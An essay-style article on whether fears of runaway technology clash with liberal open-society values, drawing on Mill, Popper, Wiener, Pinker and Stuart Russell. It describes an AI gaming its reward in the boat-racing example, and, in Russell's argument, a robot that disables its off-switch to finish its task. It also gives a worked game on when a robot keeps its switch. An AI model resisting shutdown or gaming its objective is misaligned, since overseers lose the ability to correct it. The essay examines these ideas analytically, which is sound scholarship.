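# Whether fears of runaway technology conflict with liberal open-society values

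## Liberalism, the open society and the idea of runaway technology

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of how machines, living things and societies use information to control what they do. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he defended a liberal, open society against dogma and rule from above. He also warned there that machines able to learn might make decisions that people would not accept. In 2019 the psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that these two themes "are in tension".

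The argument is that people who can see what is going wrong in their society, complain about it and change the rules should be able to do the same with their machines. Anyone who trusts such a society to correct itself therefore has less reason to fear that its technology will escape control. Many people who worry about losing control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) share Pinker's liberal values but reject this argument. The two sides disagree partly about facts, but much of the disagreement arises because they use words differently, especially "runaway".

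### Liberal commitments

"Liberal" here has its older philosophical meaning, which covers most parties in a modern democracy. Liberals in this sense want free discussion, limits on power, and progress through the growth of knowledge.

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic case for free discussion in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued mainly from the interests of the listeners. A silenced opinion may be true, and a censor who rules this out claims to be infallible. It may be partly true, and then the accepted view will stay incomplete until somebody argues the other side. Even a wholly false opinion does some good, because people who never have to defend a truth come to hold it as a prejudice and eventually forget what it means. Mill pointed out that the Catholic Church would not declare anyone a saint before hearing a "devil's advocate" argue the case against.

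Mill also considered the objection that governments raise taxes and fight wars on the strength of opinions that might be wrong, so they should be able to forbid opinions they sincerely think dangerous. He replied that acting on a belief that has survived every challenge so far is very different from protecting it from challenge, because people are entitled to act on a belief only if others are free to contradict it. Since this argument does not require certainty before action, it would allow a government to restrict a technology because of a disputed view of its dangers, provided the dispute could go on.

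Mill had a low opinion of most people's judgement, but he was hopeful because human errors are "corrigible", meaning that people correct them through experience and by arguing about what the experience means. He was writing about opinions, though, and people usually have time to refute a wrong opinion. One of the things the two sides disagree about is whether people would have time to correct a mistake involving a powerful machine.

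Karl Popper (1902–1994), an Austrian-born philosopher of science, is the most important thinker here on limits to power. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he wanted to replace the old question of who should rule with the question of how to arrange institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. His answer was democracy, because it lets voters dismiss a government without bloodshed, even if they are not wise. Between elections, other powers must hold the rulers in check. Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, quotes Popper's name for the basic problem of politics, "the control of the controller". People who fear runaway AI can put their fear in these terms, since a machine that nobody could switch off would be a controller that nobody controls, and so can people who fear the government that would have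 to police such machines.

Popper's hope of progress rested on fallibilism, the view that any of our beliefs may turn out to be wrong. Scientists make progress by exposing theories to criticism and dropping the ones that fail, and he thought citizens could treat policies the same way. But he did not think progress was guaranteed. A trend toward freedom or knowledge lasts only while the conditions behind it last, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a new technology that helps authoritarian regimes as something that might end it. An admirer of open societies can therefore accept Popper's theory without believing that these societies are safe from their own inventions.

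### Popper's open society

Popper wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) in New Zealand during the Second World War and called it his "war effort". He took the terms "open" and "closed" society from the French philosopher Henri Bergson and changed their meaning. In a closed society, magical taboos determine how people live. In an open society, people have learned to criticise taboos and to decide for themselves after discussion, and they can criticise and replace their rulers, policies and beliefs without violence. Popper's ancient examples were Sparta, which censored its citizens and restricted their contact with foreigners, and democratic Athens, where Socrates could question everything, though the city eventually put him to death.

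Popper recommended that an open society reform itself through "piecemeal engineering", changing one institution at a time to address a definite evil such as poverty or unemployment, looking at the results, and undoing what does not work. Unemployment insurance was among his examples. A government can introduce a scheme, find out whom it misses, alter the rates, and repeal it if it fails, while most of society carries on as before.

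"Utopian engineering" is the attempt to rebuild a whole society to a blueprint. Popper objected to it partly because, when planners change everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which effect. He also argued that people whose houses and livelihoods stand in the way will resist, so the planners need force to go on, and frightened people stop reporting what has gone wrong. The usual example is the forced collectivisation of Soviet farming. Harvests collapsed and some 10 million people died, partly from famine and partly because the authorities killed peasants who resisted. Yet Popper, writing in the 1940s, counted the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal. The horrors were not yet widely known, and he later came to oppose Soviet communism. The episode suggests that utopian and piecemeal engineering are easier to tell apart afterwards than at the time.

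Some philosophers doubt that every case fits Popper's distinction between piecemeal reform and remaking a whole society. Alexander (2024), in *The Open Society as an Enemy*, calls it a false dichotomy, because many problems are connected, so that solving one makes another better or worse. Reformers who only make small improvements can reach a point where they can't get to a much better result without first making things worse. Alexander proposes planning for connected problems together without trying to remake the whole society. Alexander still accepts Popper's view that nobody has the knowledge to plan a society from top to bottom, and takes the Soviet record as evidence for it.

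It is not obvious whether building advanced AI counts as piecemeal or sweeping change in Popper's sense. Pinker considers it piecemeal, arguing that engineers develop AI in increments, test it before using it, and keep adjusting it. Someone who expects AI to change most of social life within a few years could answer that it is the kind of sweeping change, with effects nobody can calculate, that Popper warned against. A worldwide scheme to prevent it might also be a change of that kind.

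Popper's other target was "historicism", the belief that history follows laws which let us prophesy its course. His best-known example was Karl Marx, who held that capitalism would inevitably end in revolution and then in communism. Popper gave two main reasons for thinking such forecasts impossible. One concerns what scientists do when they predict. Their usual predictions are conditional: if this happens, that will follow. They can say flatly that an eclipse will occur on a given date only because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, and no human society is like that. The other argument is shorter:

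1. The growth of knowledge affects the course of history.
2. Nobody can know now what people will only discover later.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* reports Hudelson's objection that Popper never showed laws of social development to be impossible, and that Marx did not hold many of the views Popper attributed to him. Popper's distinction between conditional forecasts and prophecies is still useful. He objected to prophecies such as "The machines will take over," but not to conditional statements such as "If we build such a machine without a way to stop it, we may lose control."

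Pinker also uses the word "prophecy", but by "tech prophecy" he means dark, Old Testament-style warnings that technology will bring catastrophe on a decadent age. He accuses those who issue them of technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society regardless of people's ideas, laws and institutions. This view closely resembles historicism, with technology in the place of Marx's economic forces. The accusation fits unconditional prophecies much better than conditional warnings.

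### Feedback

Feedback is information about the results of an action that a person or device uses to correct the next action. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with the setting, turns the heating on if the room is too cold, and turns it off when the room reaches the set temperature. Engineers call this negative feedback because each correction opposes the error. A helmsman does the same by hand, turning left when the boat drifts right. Wiener made the word "cybernetics" from the Greek for steersman, as The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston series, explains.

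If an electrician wires a thermostat backwards, the heating comes on when the room is too warm. The heating makes the room hotter, which keeps the heating on. This is positive feedback, in which a result strengthens its own cause.

Wiener thought of societies in the same way. An election, a newspaper report or a lawsuit carries news of a policy's effects back to people who can change the policy. Popper's piecemeal engineering is feedback applied to politics, so the two men admired much the same thing in a free society, though they described it in different terms. But feedback allows control only if the news is accurate, somebody can act on it, and the action comes in time.

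### Three senses of "runaway"

The oldest of the three senses comes from engineering and describes a process that feeds on itself, like the backwards thermostat. Early telephone amplifiers had this fault. According to Kevin Kelly's *Heron's regulator, Drebbel's thermostat, and Watt's governor*, their parts decayed until the device magnified its own small errors, and the growing error swamped the system. Engineers said that the amplifier would "run away". H. S. Black of Bell Laboratories corrected the fault with a feedback loop. The corresponding worry about AI is that a system able to improve its own design would use each improvement to make the next one, faster than people could follow.

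A machine may also run away by pursuing the wrong goal, even if its control loop works perfectly. Pinker gives the example, in order to dismiss it, of an AI that is told to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level and floods a town to do it. The usual word for this fault is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. Institutions made of people have a similar problem. Alexander recounts that Soviet planners judged factories by how much raw material they used, so the factories made bigger sofas, and chandeliers so heavy that they might tear out of the ceiling. A misaligned machine is not a runaway if its operators notice the fault and can change the setting. Runaway AI is AI that people can no longer correct or stop and that pursues ends its makers did not intend.

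In the remaining sense, machines may do just what their owners ask, but society cannot refuse them. Nobody seems to be in charge, even though the machines have no will of their own. Each firm or army adopts a technology because its rivals have it or soon will, and holding back alone would be ruinous. Once a town has spread out around the car, a household that dislikes cars may have to buy one anyway. The grimmest example is an arms race, such as the nuclear one that alarmed Wiener.

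People who warn about runaway AI usually mean that it would pursue the wrong goal, and they often add that it would improve itself too quickly for anyone to correct the goal in time. Pinker attacks both ideas, but he traces them to the assumption that society cannot decline or shape a technology. A critic can reject that assumption and still worry, because people who are free to decide what they build may decide badly without knowing it. Pinker's reply is that people who are free to choose will also choose to test. His advice about a malevolent and tamperproof "Doomsday Computer" is not to build one. That is good advice if a society can decline to build something its rivals are building, so the question of whether society can refuse a technology matters more to his case than he allows.

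Some people who fear that an AI will pursue the wrong goal think this could pose an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Because the loss must be permanent, a war that kills millions is not an existential catastrophe if the survivors can rebuild. Misalignment and existential risk are separate ideas. A misaligned system may do no worse than waste its owner's money, and an existential catastrophe could come from a disease or a nuclear war with no AI involved.

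### Three claims

Pinker makes three claims about these fears, and readers on both sides tend to run them together.

Pinker claims that fears of runaway technology are in tension with liberal values, which is a weaker claim than that they contradict those values. He asks people to weigh the threat of a machine-backed fascism against the strength of liberal institutions, and a person can do this and stay worried. Even an outright contradiction would not show which belief to give up, since one could keep the fear and have a little less confidence in the open society's powers.

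He also claims that the fears are mistaken, calling them "chimerical". This claim is about how machines work and how well institutions cope with them, so an analysis of liberalism cannot settle it, and a consistent liberal can be wrong about it.

Pinker also claims that voicing these fears does harm. Panic over suitcase nuclear bombs and home-made bioweapons, he writes, pushes governments to prove they are doing something, for instance by collecting phone records in bulk. The example is weaker than it looks, because in the same passage he calls these measures more theatre than oppression and denies that they had any significant effect on freedom. The claim could still hold in other cases, even where the warning is true, since true warnings can also cause panic.

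Mill saw a problem with arguments of this kind. He wrote that people who want to suppress an opinion as harmful think they can ignore whether it is true, but its truth is part of its usefulness. Pinker does not propose suppressing anything, but judging the harm of the warnings still requires judging the danger, because if the danger is real, the harm of panic has to be weighed against the harm of staying quiet.

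## What Norbert Wiener warned of and what he wanted done

Wiener had helped build the kind of machine he later warned about. During the Second World War he devised a mathematical theory of prediction for anti-aircraft guns. A gunner has to aim at where the aeroplane will be when the shell arrives, so Wiener's method estimated its future position from its recent path and the record of many earlier flights. He then spent almost twenty years writing about what such machines might do to society. In the 1940s he chiefly feared the people who would own them. By 1960 he also feared that even well-meaning owners might not be able to stop them in time.

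### The refusal of 1947

After the war, a scientist working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company asked Wiener for a paper he had written for the National Defense Research Committee, a wartime government body. Wiener (1947) refused in an open letter, which the *Atlantic Monthly* printed that January. Scholars customarily gave information to anyone who seriously asked for it, but Wiener thought Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that doing so "is not a necessarily innocent act". He believed that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had put unlimited power into the hands of the people they least trusted, and that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. He thought guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians and would protect nobody at home.

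He admitted that his refusal would not keep the paper secret, because the government owned it and the company could request it from them. He was glad the paper was out of print only because this gave him an occasion to raise the moral question, and he sent the letter to other scientists so that they could make up their own minds. But he wrote that he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

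In the same letter, Wiener attacked official secrecy. Wartime rules had stopped scientists on related projects, and sometimes on the same project, from talking freely. If such rules continued in peacetime, he expected them to make scientists irresponsible and eventually kill science. He accepted that some limits on the exchange of ideas were necessary, but he would not accept censorship in which he did not take part.

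### The warning in *Cybernetics*

A year later, in *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) seemed to take the opposite view of withholding. He thought he and his colleagues had started a science with great power for good and evil, and could only hand it over to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima". He expected automatic machinery to do to routine brain work what the steam shovel had done to digging. No labourer could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel, and he thought people of average ability might soon have nothing to sell that anyone would buy.

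Wiener argued that researchers could not suppress the new technical developments, because these "belong to the age". Suppression would only leave the work to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". He recommended that researchers make sure a large public understood what was happening, and that they keep their own work to fields far from war and exploitation, such as physiology.

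Wiener tried to follow his own advice by taking his warning about automation to senior people in the Congress of Industrial Organizations, an American union federation. They were sympathetic, but they agreed with him that union officials knew about wages and conditions and were unprepared for a question this large. *Norbert Wiener* (dusan, 2013) recounts that *The New York Times* invited him in 1949 to describe the coming machine age, then asked for a rewrite and never published the result. A researcher found the essay in an archive in 2012.

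In the longer term, Wiener wanted a society that valued things other than buying and selling, which he said would take planning and struggle. He hoped the struggle would stay "on the plane of ideas" but did not promise that it would. Some of his friends believed that a better understanding of society would outweigh the power that the new machines gave to the unscrupulous. He called this "a very slight hope".

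### A society that hears from its members

Wiener held that messages hold a society together, and that a community extends only as far as information travels effectively. In a village, people see the results of what they do. Neighbours notice who needs help, and a habitual cheat eventually finds life so uncomfortable that he leaves. Wiener called this self-correction homeostasis, the biologists' word for how a body keeps its temperature steady.

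Wiener thought large societies correct themselves badly because the people with the most power hear least from everyone else. Their wealth protects them from hunger and their privacy from public opinion, and they own the newspapers and radio stations that would have to carry any complaint. He considered control of the means of communication the most important obstacle to self-correction. He concluded that the state is usually "stupider than most of its components" because it has less usable information than the people in it.

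Two years after *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1950) used this picture in *The Human Use of Human Beings* to protest against organisations whose leaders pass orders down but get no reports back. His example of missing feedback was a lift whose doors open when the lift is due, whether or not it has arrived. If the lift is late, a passenger may step into an empty shaft. A government has much the same problem when nobody dares to tell it how its policies turned out.

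Wiener's case against secrecy was partly practical. During the war, an equation he had helped to solve came up in three separate military projects. Secrecy kept the groups apart, so they had in effect to discover the solution three times, which he estimated caused a delay of six months to a year or more. He thought an enemy who stole the result would have had to make very good use of it to do as much harm as the delay. He also didn't think secrecy could last. He reckoned that a physicist who knows a problem has an answer is already halfway to finding it. The one secret about the atomic bomb that the United States might have kept was that such a bomb was possible, and the country had already revealed that to everyone. He argued that, in the long run, a country that arms itself also arms its enemies, and then has to find a defence against its own invention.

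Wiener was just as hostile to enforced belief. The first edition ends with an attack on the FBI as a political censor, on loyalty oaths for teachers and on congressional committees that hunted for communists. Americans, he wrote, had copied their opponents' methods without any faith to justify them. Steve Heims, who introduced a 1989 reprint of the book, regretted that the 1954 revision had lost some of this bluntness.

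The revised text argues more calmly that nature is hard to understand but does not change its methods to fool investigators. A physicist can therefore be trusting, and would waste a career guarding against tricks that nobody was playing. Detectives, soldiers and members of militant movements learn to be suspicious. Wiener thought that people who see a hidden enemy everywhere end up hunting witches, and he grouped Senator Joseph McCarthy with Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's secret police chief. He also treated the Catholic Church and the Communist Party as similar threats to free opinion, a comparison that a liberal Catholic could fairly have resented.

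In 1961 Wiener took the complaint to a Soviet audience, arguing in *Voprosy Filosofii*, a Moscow philosophy journal, that every generation has to reassess how science serves society. The journal printed a longer article beside his, correcting him from a Marxist standpoint. In his 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener said he would have expected much the same reaction from Americans. He argued that Marx and Adam Smith had both written about an industrial world that no longer existed, and he called his own position "neither pro- nor anticommunist but antirigidity", a position Popper could have endorsed.

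### The *machine à gouverner*

Wiener took the phrase *machine à gouverner*, or "governing machine", from Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar who reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in December 1948. Dubarle imagined a machine that would collect data on production, markets and opinion, calculate what was likely to happen, and find the best decision for the state. It would treat politics as a game in the sense of John von Neumann's game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every game at once. It could defeat any citizen without violence by offering a choice between ruin and cooperation with its plan.

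Dubarle did not expect the machine soon, because it would need too much data and because people change their behaviour in response to events. He cited the Gallup Poll's failure in the American election of 1948. He thought people would become predictable enough only if most of them were so ignorant that a skilled player could exploit them, or if they willingly left their decisions to a few. He feared a world state that kept its subjects statistically happy through deliberate injustice.

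Wiener quoted the review at length but saw a different danger, that one person or a small group might use the machine to tighten their control over everyone else. He thought the machine was "far too crude" to take over on its own. Leaders might even govern without it, using techniques that took just as little account of what people are like. He thought Washington and Moscow were already doing something of the kind with game theory. He saw the same danger in government bureaus, armies and corporations, which he described as machines of flesh and blood when they used people as cogs.

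Wiener thought that people's variety protected them from domination by machines. A machine could not allow for everything that real people might do, so it could dominate only a society whose members hardly differed from one another. This is a liberal defence, since it makes a free and varied society part of the protection against the machine. But it depended partly on how crude the machines were in the early 1950s, and Wiener wrote only that their weakness had saved people "so far".

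### The argument of 1960

Within a few years the machines were less crude. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a checkers (draughts) program that improved with practice and could beat him after ten to twenty hours. Wiener (1960) used the program as his main example in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*.

A checkers program cannot examine every possible game, so it gives each legal move a score, for example:

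score = 9 × command of the board + 4 × mobility + 4 × pieces

Suppose move A gains one unit of command, while move B gains one unit of mobility and two of pieces. With weights of 9 for command, 4 for mobility and 4 for pieces, move A scores 9 and move B scores 12, so the program plays B. From time to time the program stops playing, reviews its past games, and looks for the weights that best separate wins from losses. It might change the weights to 10, 3 and 2, the figures Wiener later used as an illustration. Move A now scores 10 and move B scores 7, so the program plays A. The programmer wrote the scoring rule and the procedure for revising it, but never decided that A was the better move.

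Wiener's argument runs as follows.

1. A machine that learns can find strategies that its maker did not foresee.
2. It works much faster than people do, so they may understand what it is doing only after it has finished.
3. Control by feedback may then fail, because people do not learn in time that they should intervene.
4. Where a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for correction, they must give it the right purpose at the start.

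Wiener granted that people might in principle come to understand any machine they build, "sooner or later", but he worried that they would understand it too late for the knowledge to be useful. He compared the operators to a driver who sees a wall but brakes too late to avoid hitting it. He also compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but send back no information about the body's position, leaving them unable to stand. In the same way, an operator with a working off-switch may not know when to press it.

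Wiener took his best-known illustration from Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. A boy enchants a broom to fetch water, does not know the spell that stops it, and nearly drowns before his master comes home. Wiener pointed out that a library full of spells would not help the boy if he had to look up the right one while the water rose. He also described a bottle factory that a machine runs for maximum output. The owner may go bankrupt because he finds out six months late that nobody is buying the bottles. Both the broom and the factory are dangerous because the damage grows before anyone learns of it, even though neither is clever and the factory isn't especially fast.

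Wiener's most serious example was the war game. He thought it likely that armies would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to teach it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to practise on a game, and somebody would have to write the rules for winning. If those rules left out something people cared about, the machine might win by those rules and sacrifice everything else, including the nation's survival.

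In 1964 Wiener gave another reason to expect the machine's rules to be bad. Nobody had experience of a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so the rules would rest on guesses. People who guessed that the damage would be small could pass for patriots, and they had the support of generals and missile companies. People with an interest in underestimating the damage would then set the machine's purpose.

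Wiener wrote in 1960 that a machine's purpose should be "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". In *God and Golem* he used W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" to show how hard this is. A father wishes on a magic paw for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener had earlier compared machines that cannot learn to the paw, and machines that can learn to the genie in the bottle, which has no obligation to decide as its owner would. By 1964 he expected learning machines to be literal-minded too.

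Most of his remedies in that book keep people involved in the machine's work. He would have hated to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle he could use to take over. He wanted an expert to correct a translating machine at every stage, and doctors to finish the diagnoses that a medical machine began. He thought failsafe devices, which make a machine break down in a harmless way, were useful against dangers people had already recognised but of very little value against others.

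### Samuel's reply

Samuel replied in *Science* later in 1960 with an article he called a refutation. He argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that somebody has not put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he wrote, are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down.

Wiener had begun his own article by rejecting the saying that nothing comes out of a machine except what went in, and he answered it more fully in *God and Golem*. He wrote that the saying was true in one sense, because the designer had built in the machine's capacity to learn. But he argued that if Samuel had foreseen all the habits of his checkers program, he should have had no difficulty beating it, and for a while it beat him regularly. Wiener also acknowledged that Samuel was no checkers expert and could win again after more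 practice.

Samuel and Wiener were largely arguing about different things. Samuel was right that his program had no will, and Wiener had invited the objection by comparing machines to clever Greek slaves who secretly ruled their Roman masters. But Wiener's 1960 argument doesn't depend on machines having a will, since the broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" has none. It requires only the derived intentions that Samuel allowed for, because a result can follow strictly from a programmer's rules even if the programmer never imagined it.

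Present-day learning systems strengthen Wiener's point about foresight. Samuel chose the features that his program scored, whereas engineers who train a large neural network choose its general layout, training data and measure of success. Training then sets billions of numerical weights, which researchers can interpret only in part. Everything in the network still came from somewhere, as Samuel said it must, but knowing this does little to help anyone predict what the network will do.

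Wiener had named Go as a game that would go on challenging engineers. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one, and expert commentators thought one of its moves was a mistake until they saw how well it worked. That year OpenAI also described a program that its researchers had trained to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. This closely resembles a victory on points in Wiener's war game, but it happened only in a video game, and the researchers could see the problem and change the reward. The example supports his claim about badly chosen purposes, but whether people will find out too late, as he also claimed, depends on how much a system can do before anyone looks.

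### Publishing and withholding

In 1947 Wiener withheld a paper from a company, and in 1948 he told his readers that suppression would only help the least responsible engineers. The two can look inconsistent, but he knew the company could get the paper from the government, so he was publicly refusing to help, not trying to suppress it. Any liberal society should have room for such a refusal, and it fits his wish for an informed public. He did not come to regard it as a lapse. According to Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Call for Ethical Engagement*, he gave a full chapter of his 1956 autobiography to the ideas behind it.

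His intention to hold back future work is harder to defend, because by his own reasoning somebody with fewer scruples would find the same results. He does not seem to have followed this intention strictly, since in 1949 he published a book on the mathematics of prediction, with engineering applications, though perhaps he judged it harmless. Withholding results might at least have gained time, and Wiener wrote that a decade is long in the life of a scientific secret, but he did not use this argument to defend his refusal.

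Wiener might have said that it matters who decides. Officials had imposed wartime secrecy on scientists, whereas he had chosen his own silence and given his reasons. This removes most of the contradiction, but it leaves a problem for open inquiry, because nobody can criticise a result they have not seen or check whether the author was right to think it dangerous. Wiener left that judgement to each scientist's conscience, without the outside check that Popper wanted on anyone in control.

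His advice to work only in harmless fields has a similar weakness, since it leaves weapons and automation to the people he trusted least. Most of his other remedies would improve feedback, and a liberal can easily accept them. He wanted open channels of communication, a public that understood the machines, an end to loyalty tests, and people who could step in when a machine went wrong.

Wiener also distinguished between seeking knowledge and using it. He thought that people dull their intelligence when they set fixed limits on their curiosity, but in 1960 he had called it naive to assume that the faster they put new powers to use, the better. Mill's argument for free discussion is compatible with this caution.

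One of his demands fits less well with an open society. Wiener wrote that if nobody can correct a machine once it has started, its designers must foresee every step of the process, because they cannot look a little way ahead and adjust as difficulties arise. This is closer to the utopian engineering that Popper rejected than to the piecemeal engineering he favored. Pinker's charge of tension has some force here, but only for machines that people cannot interrupt. Wiener wanted people to keep a way to interrupt the others.

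## Pinker's argument that dystopian warnings conflict with liberal values

Pinker wrote his essay for *Possible Minds* (2019), a collection for which the editor John Brockman asked twenty-five people to think about AI, starting from Wiener's book. Several of the others thought Wiener had foreseen the future and repeated his worries in stronger form. Pinker instead admired the book for explaining how ideas can affect the physical world. A belief or a law is a pattern of information in people's brains, and it can change history by regulating what they do, with nothing mystical involved. Pinker thought this view should have made Wiener less afraid of machines.

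### The argument step by step

Pinker does not number his premises, but they run roughly like this:

1. Ideas, norms and institutions are causes, and they shape a society at least as much as its machines or its geography do.
2. An open society has channels that carry news of how things are going to the people who make decisions, and it uses that news to adapt its norms and institutions.
3. So an open society can bring technology under human purposes.
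4. Tech prophets leave these norms and institutions out of their forecasts, or badly underrate them.
5. Their forecasts therefore amount to technological determinism, and events keep refuting them.

Steps 1 to 3 support the claim that liberal hope and technological dread are in tension. Steps 4 and 5 support the claim that the dread is mistaken, but they show at most that the prophets argue badly, and a bad argument can have a true conclusion. To show that the fears are false, Pinker needs his further points about how intelligent machines work. He argues separately that the warnings do harm. None of the five steps shows this, though Step 1 allows for it, since if ideas are causes, frightening ideas are causes too.

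The argument falls short of a contradiction because Pinker claims in step 3 only that an open society *can* tame its technology. Such a society may still fail to do so. To get a contradiction, Pinker would have to claim that an open society always tames its technology in time. He doesn't claim this, and Popper would have rejected such a claim as prophecy.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that engineers will one day build an AI with a catastrophic fault. If institutions catch half of such faults in time, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If they catch nine in ten, it is 3%. Anyone who becomes more confident in liberal institutions should therefore become less afraid, which is Pinker's point. But the fear disappears only if institutions catch every fault, and 3% is still a high risk if the loss would be permanent.

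Step 2 also describes a society whose channels work. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?*, Pinker gave some modest examples of this. Readers were learning to distrust machine-written text, and journalists had already dropped the gimmick of letting ChatGPT write their columns about it. Wiener was less sure about the larger channels, because he thought the most powerful people heard the least. He could, without contradiction, praise a society whose channels work and fear what machines would do in one whose channels worked badly.

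The charge of determinism in step 5 fits some people better than others. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball complains that the AI industry has profited from a story in which technical advance is "tantamount to an inevitable law of nature". Someone who says that a rival will build a dangerous machine whatever anyone decides is a determinist in Pinker's sense, but someone who asks governments to slow the work down assumes, as Pinker does in step 1, that laws and institutions can change what engineers build.

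To show that events have refuted dystopian forecasts, Pinker mentions the numbers 1984 and 2001, which come from works of fiction. The wider record gives him more support. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear winter, exhausted resources, mass starvation and other disasters that people expected from industrial technology, and observes that civilisation is still standing. But the same essay grants that readers should judge each prediction on its own reasoning, apart from the trend. The record also could never include a correct forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be left to look back on it. And some forecasts fail because people act on them. Brockman's introduction to Pinker's essay lists the Y2K bug among the false alarms, but companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars beforehand repairing old software that stored years as two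 digits and might have misread the year 2000. People still argue about how much of that work was necessary.

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

Pinker begins his case against fears of runaway AI by distinguishing intelligence from motivation. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and says the goal has to come from somewhere else. In humans, reasoning comes with a drive to beat rivals and pile up resources because we evolved through natural selection, which is competitive. Engineers don't need to build that drive into a machine.

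Many of the people Pinker is arguing with accept that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) made the fear of runaway AI widely known, calls this the orthogonality thesis. Pinker concludes that a brilliant machine need not want to rule us, while Bostrom concludes that it need not care what happens to us. Both conclusions follow, and Bostrom's is enough to worry about if a machine has reason to get us out of its way.

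Pinker calls stories about machines that pursue a badly chosen goal "self-refuting" because they assume that engineers would be gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it. They also assume that the machine could rewire brains but not work out what its makers meant. In his view, weighing conflicting goals and understanding what a speaker intends are part of intelligence, so a machine that lacked these abilities would not be very intelligent.

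He also argues that a mind is a set of tools for particular problems, not a kind of fuel that a machine could have without limit. It has to learn about the world one subject at a time, by trying out explanations, and a faster processor does not speed up an experiment or a harvest. A machine seeking power, he says, would be an "impotent brain in a vat" unless people built its chips, supplied its electricity and connected it to things it could move.

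### Stuart Russell's reply

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, also wrote a chapter for *Possible Minds*. He argued there, and again when he and Pinker talked on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in 2020, that almost any goal will give a machine a reason to resist being stopped, even if it has no wish to dominate.

His usual example is a robot that fetches coffee. Delivering the coffee is worth 1 point to the robot, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. It can expect 0.9 points if it leaves the switch alone and the full point if it disables the switch first, so it will disable the switch whenever doing so lowers its score by less than 0.1 points. It doesn't need a survival instinct to do this, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. The same calculation applies to curing a disease or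 running a warehouse, and a similar one gives the machine a reason to acquire money, computers and anything else that makes success more likely.

Pinker answers that no sane engineer would build such a robot. In a January 2019 letter, printed as Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*, he accused Russell of a "two-step" common among people who spread fear of AI. They imagine a technology without obvious safeguards and then point out that it must have safeguards. Pinker agrees that it must, as even his food processor has a safety guard, and says this is why nobody would ever run a machine with the single goal of making paperclips.

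Engineers can make a guard for a food processor because they know what a finger is and where the blade is. But for a machine that plans, they would have to write down everything people care about that its plans might damage, and Russell doubts that they can. Adding more goals protects only the things somebody remembered to add. He proposes leaving the machine unsure of what people want and letting it learn from them. In 2016, he and his colleagues modeled this as a small game between a person and a robot.

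Suppose the robot has a plan that it believes has an 80% chance of pleasing its owner, worth +10, and a 20% chance of doing harm, worth −30. The robot has three options:

- If it goes ahead without asking, it can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, it gets 0.
- If it lets the owner decide, the owner allows the good plan and stops the bad one, so it can expect 0.8 × 10 = 8.

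The robot therefore keeps its off-switch working, because the owner knows something that it does not. If the robot were certain its plan was good, it would gain nothing by asking, and it would lose by asking if it also thought the owner sometimes stopped good plans by mistake. So the method works only while the robot stays uncertain and the owner's judgement is fairly good, and nobody has shown how to guarantee that uncertainty in a large trained network. Popper might have liked this remedy, since it amounts to building fallibilism into a machine.

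Pinker could say that Russell has done what Pinker always said engineers would do. Freitas-Groff (2018), in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, thought for similar reasons that the two camps should not be far apart, and could not see what harm a few people working on the problem would do. Pinker and Russell differ mainly over where safeguards come from. Pinker thinks a mature engineering culture supplies them as a matter of course, and he cites the long fall in accidental deaths as evidence. Russell thinks this safeguard is an unsolved research problem, which engineers will solve only if somebody takes the danger seriously enough to work on it.

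Russell also has a reply to the claim that designers would test their systems. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he suggested that social media programs that select content to get clicks can learn to make their users more predictable, for instance by pushing them toward extreme views. The companies did test these programs, but they tested for clicks. Researchers dispute how much the programs change users in this way.

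### What AI has become able to do

Part of Pinker's case in 2019 was that AI at the time worked only on narrow problems that required no abstract or step-by-step reasoning. He called each system an "idiot savant". Three years later he joined an email debate about GPT-3, OpenAI's text-prediction program, which could write passable prose. Aaronson recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker was among those more impressed by its blunders than by its abilities.

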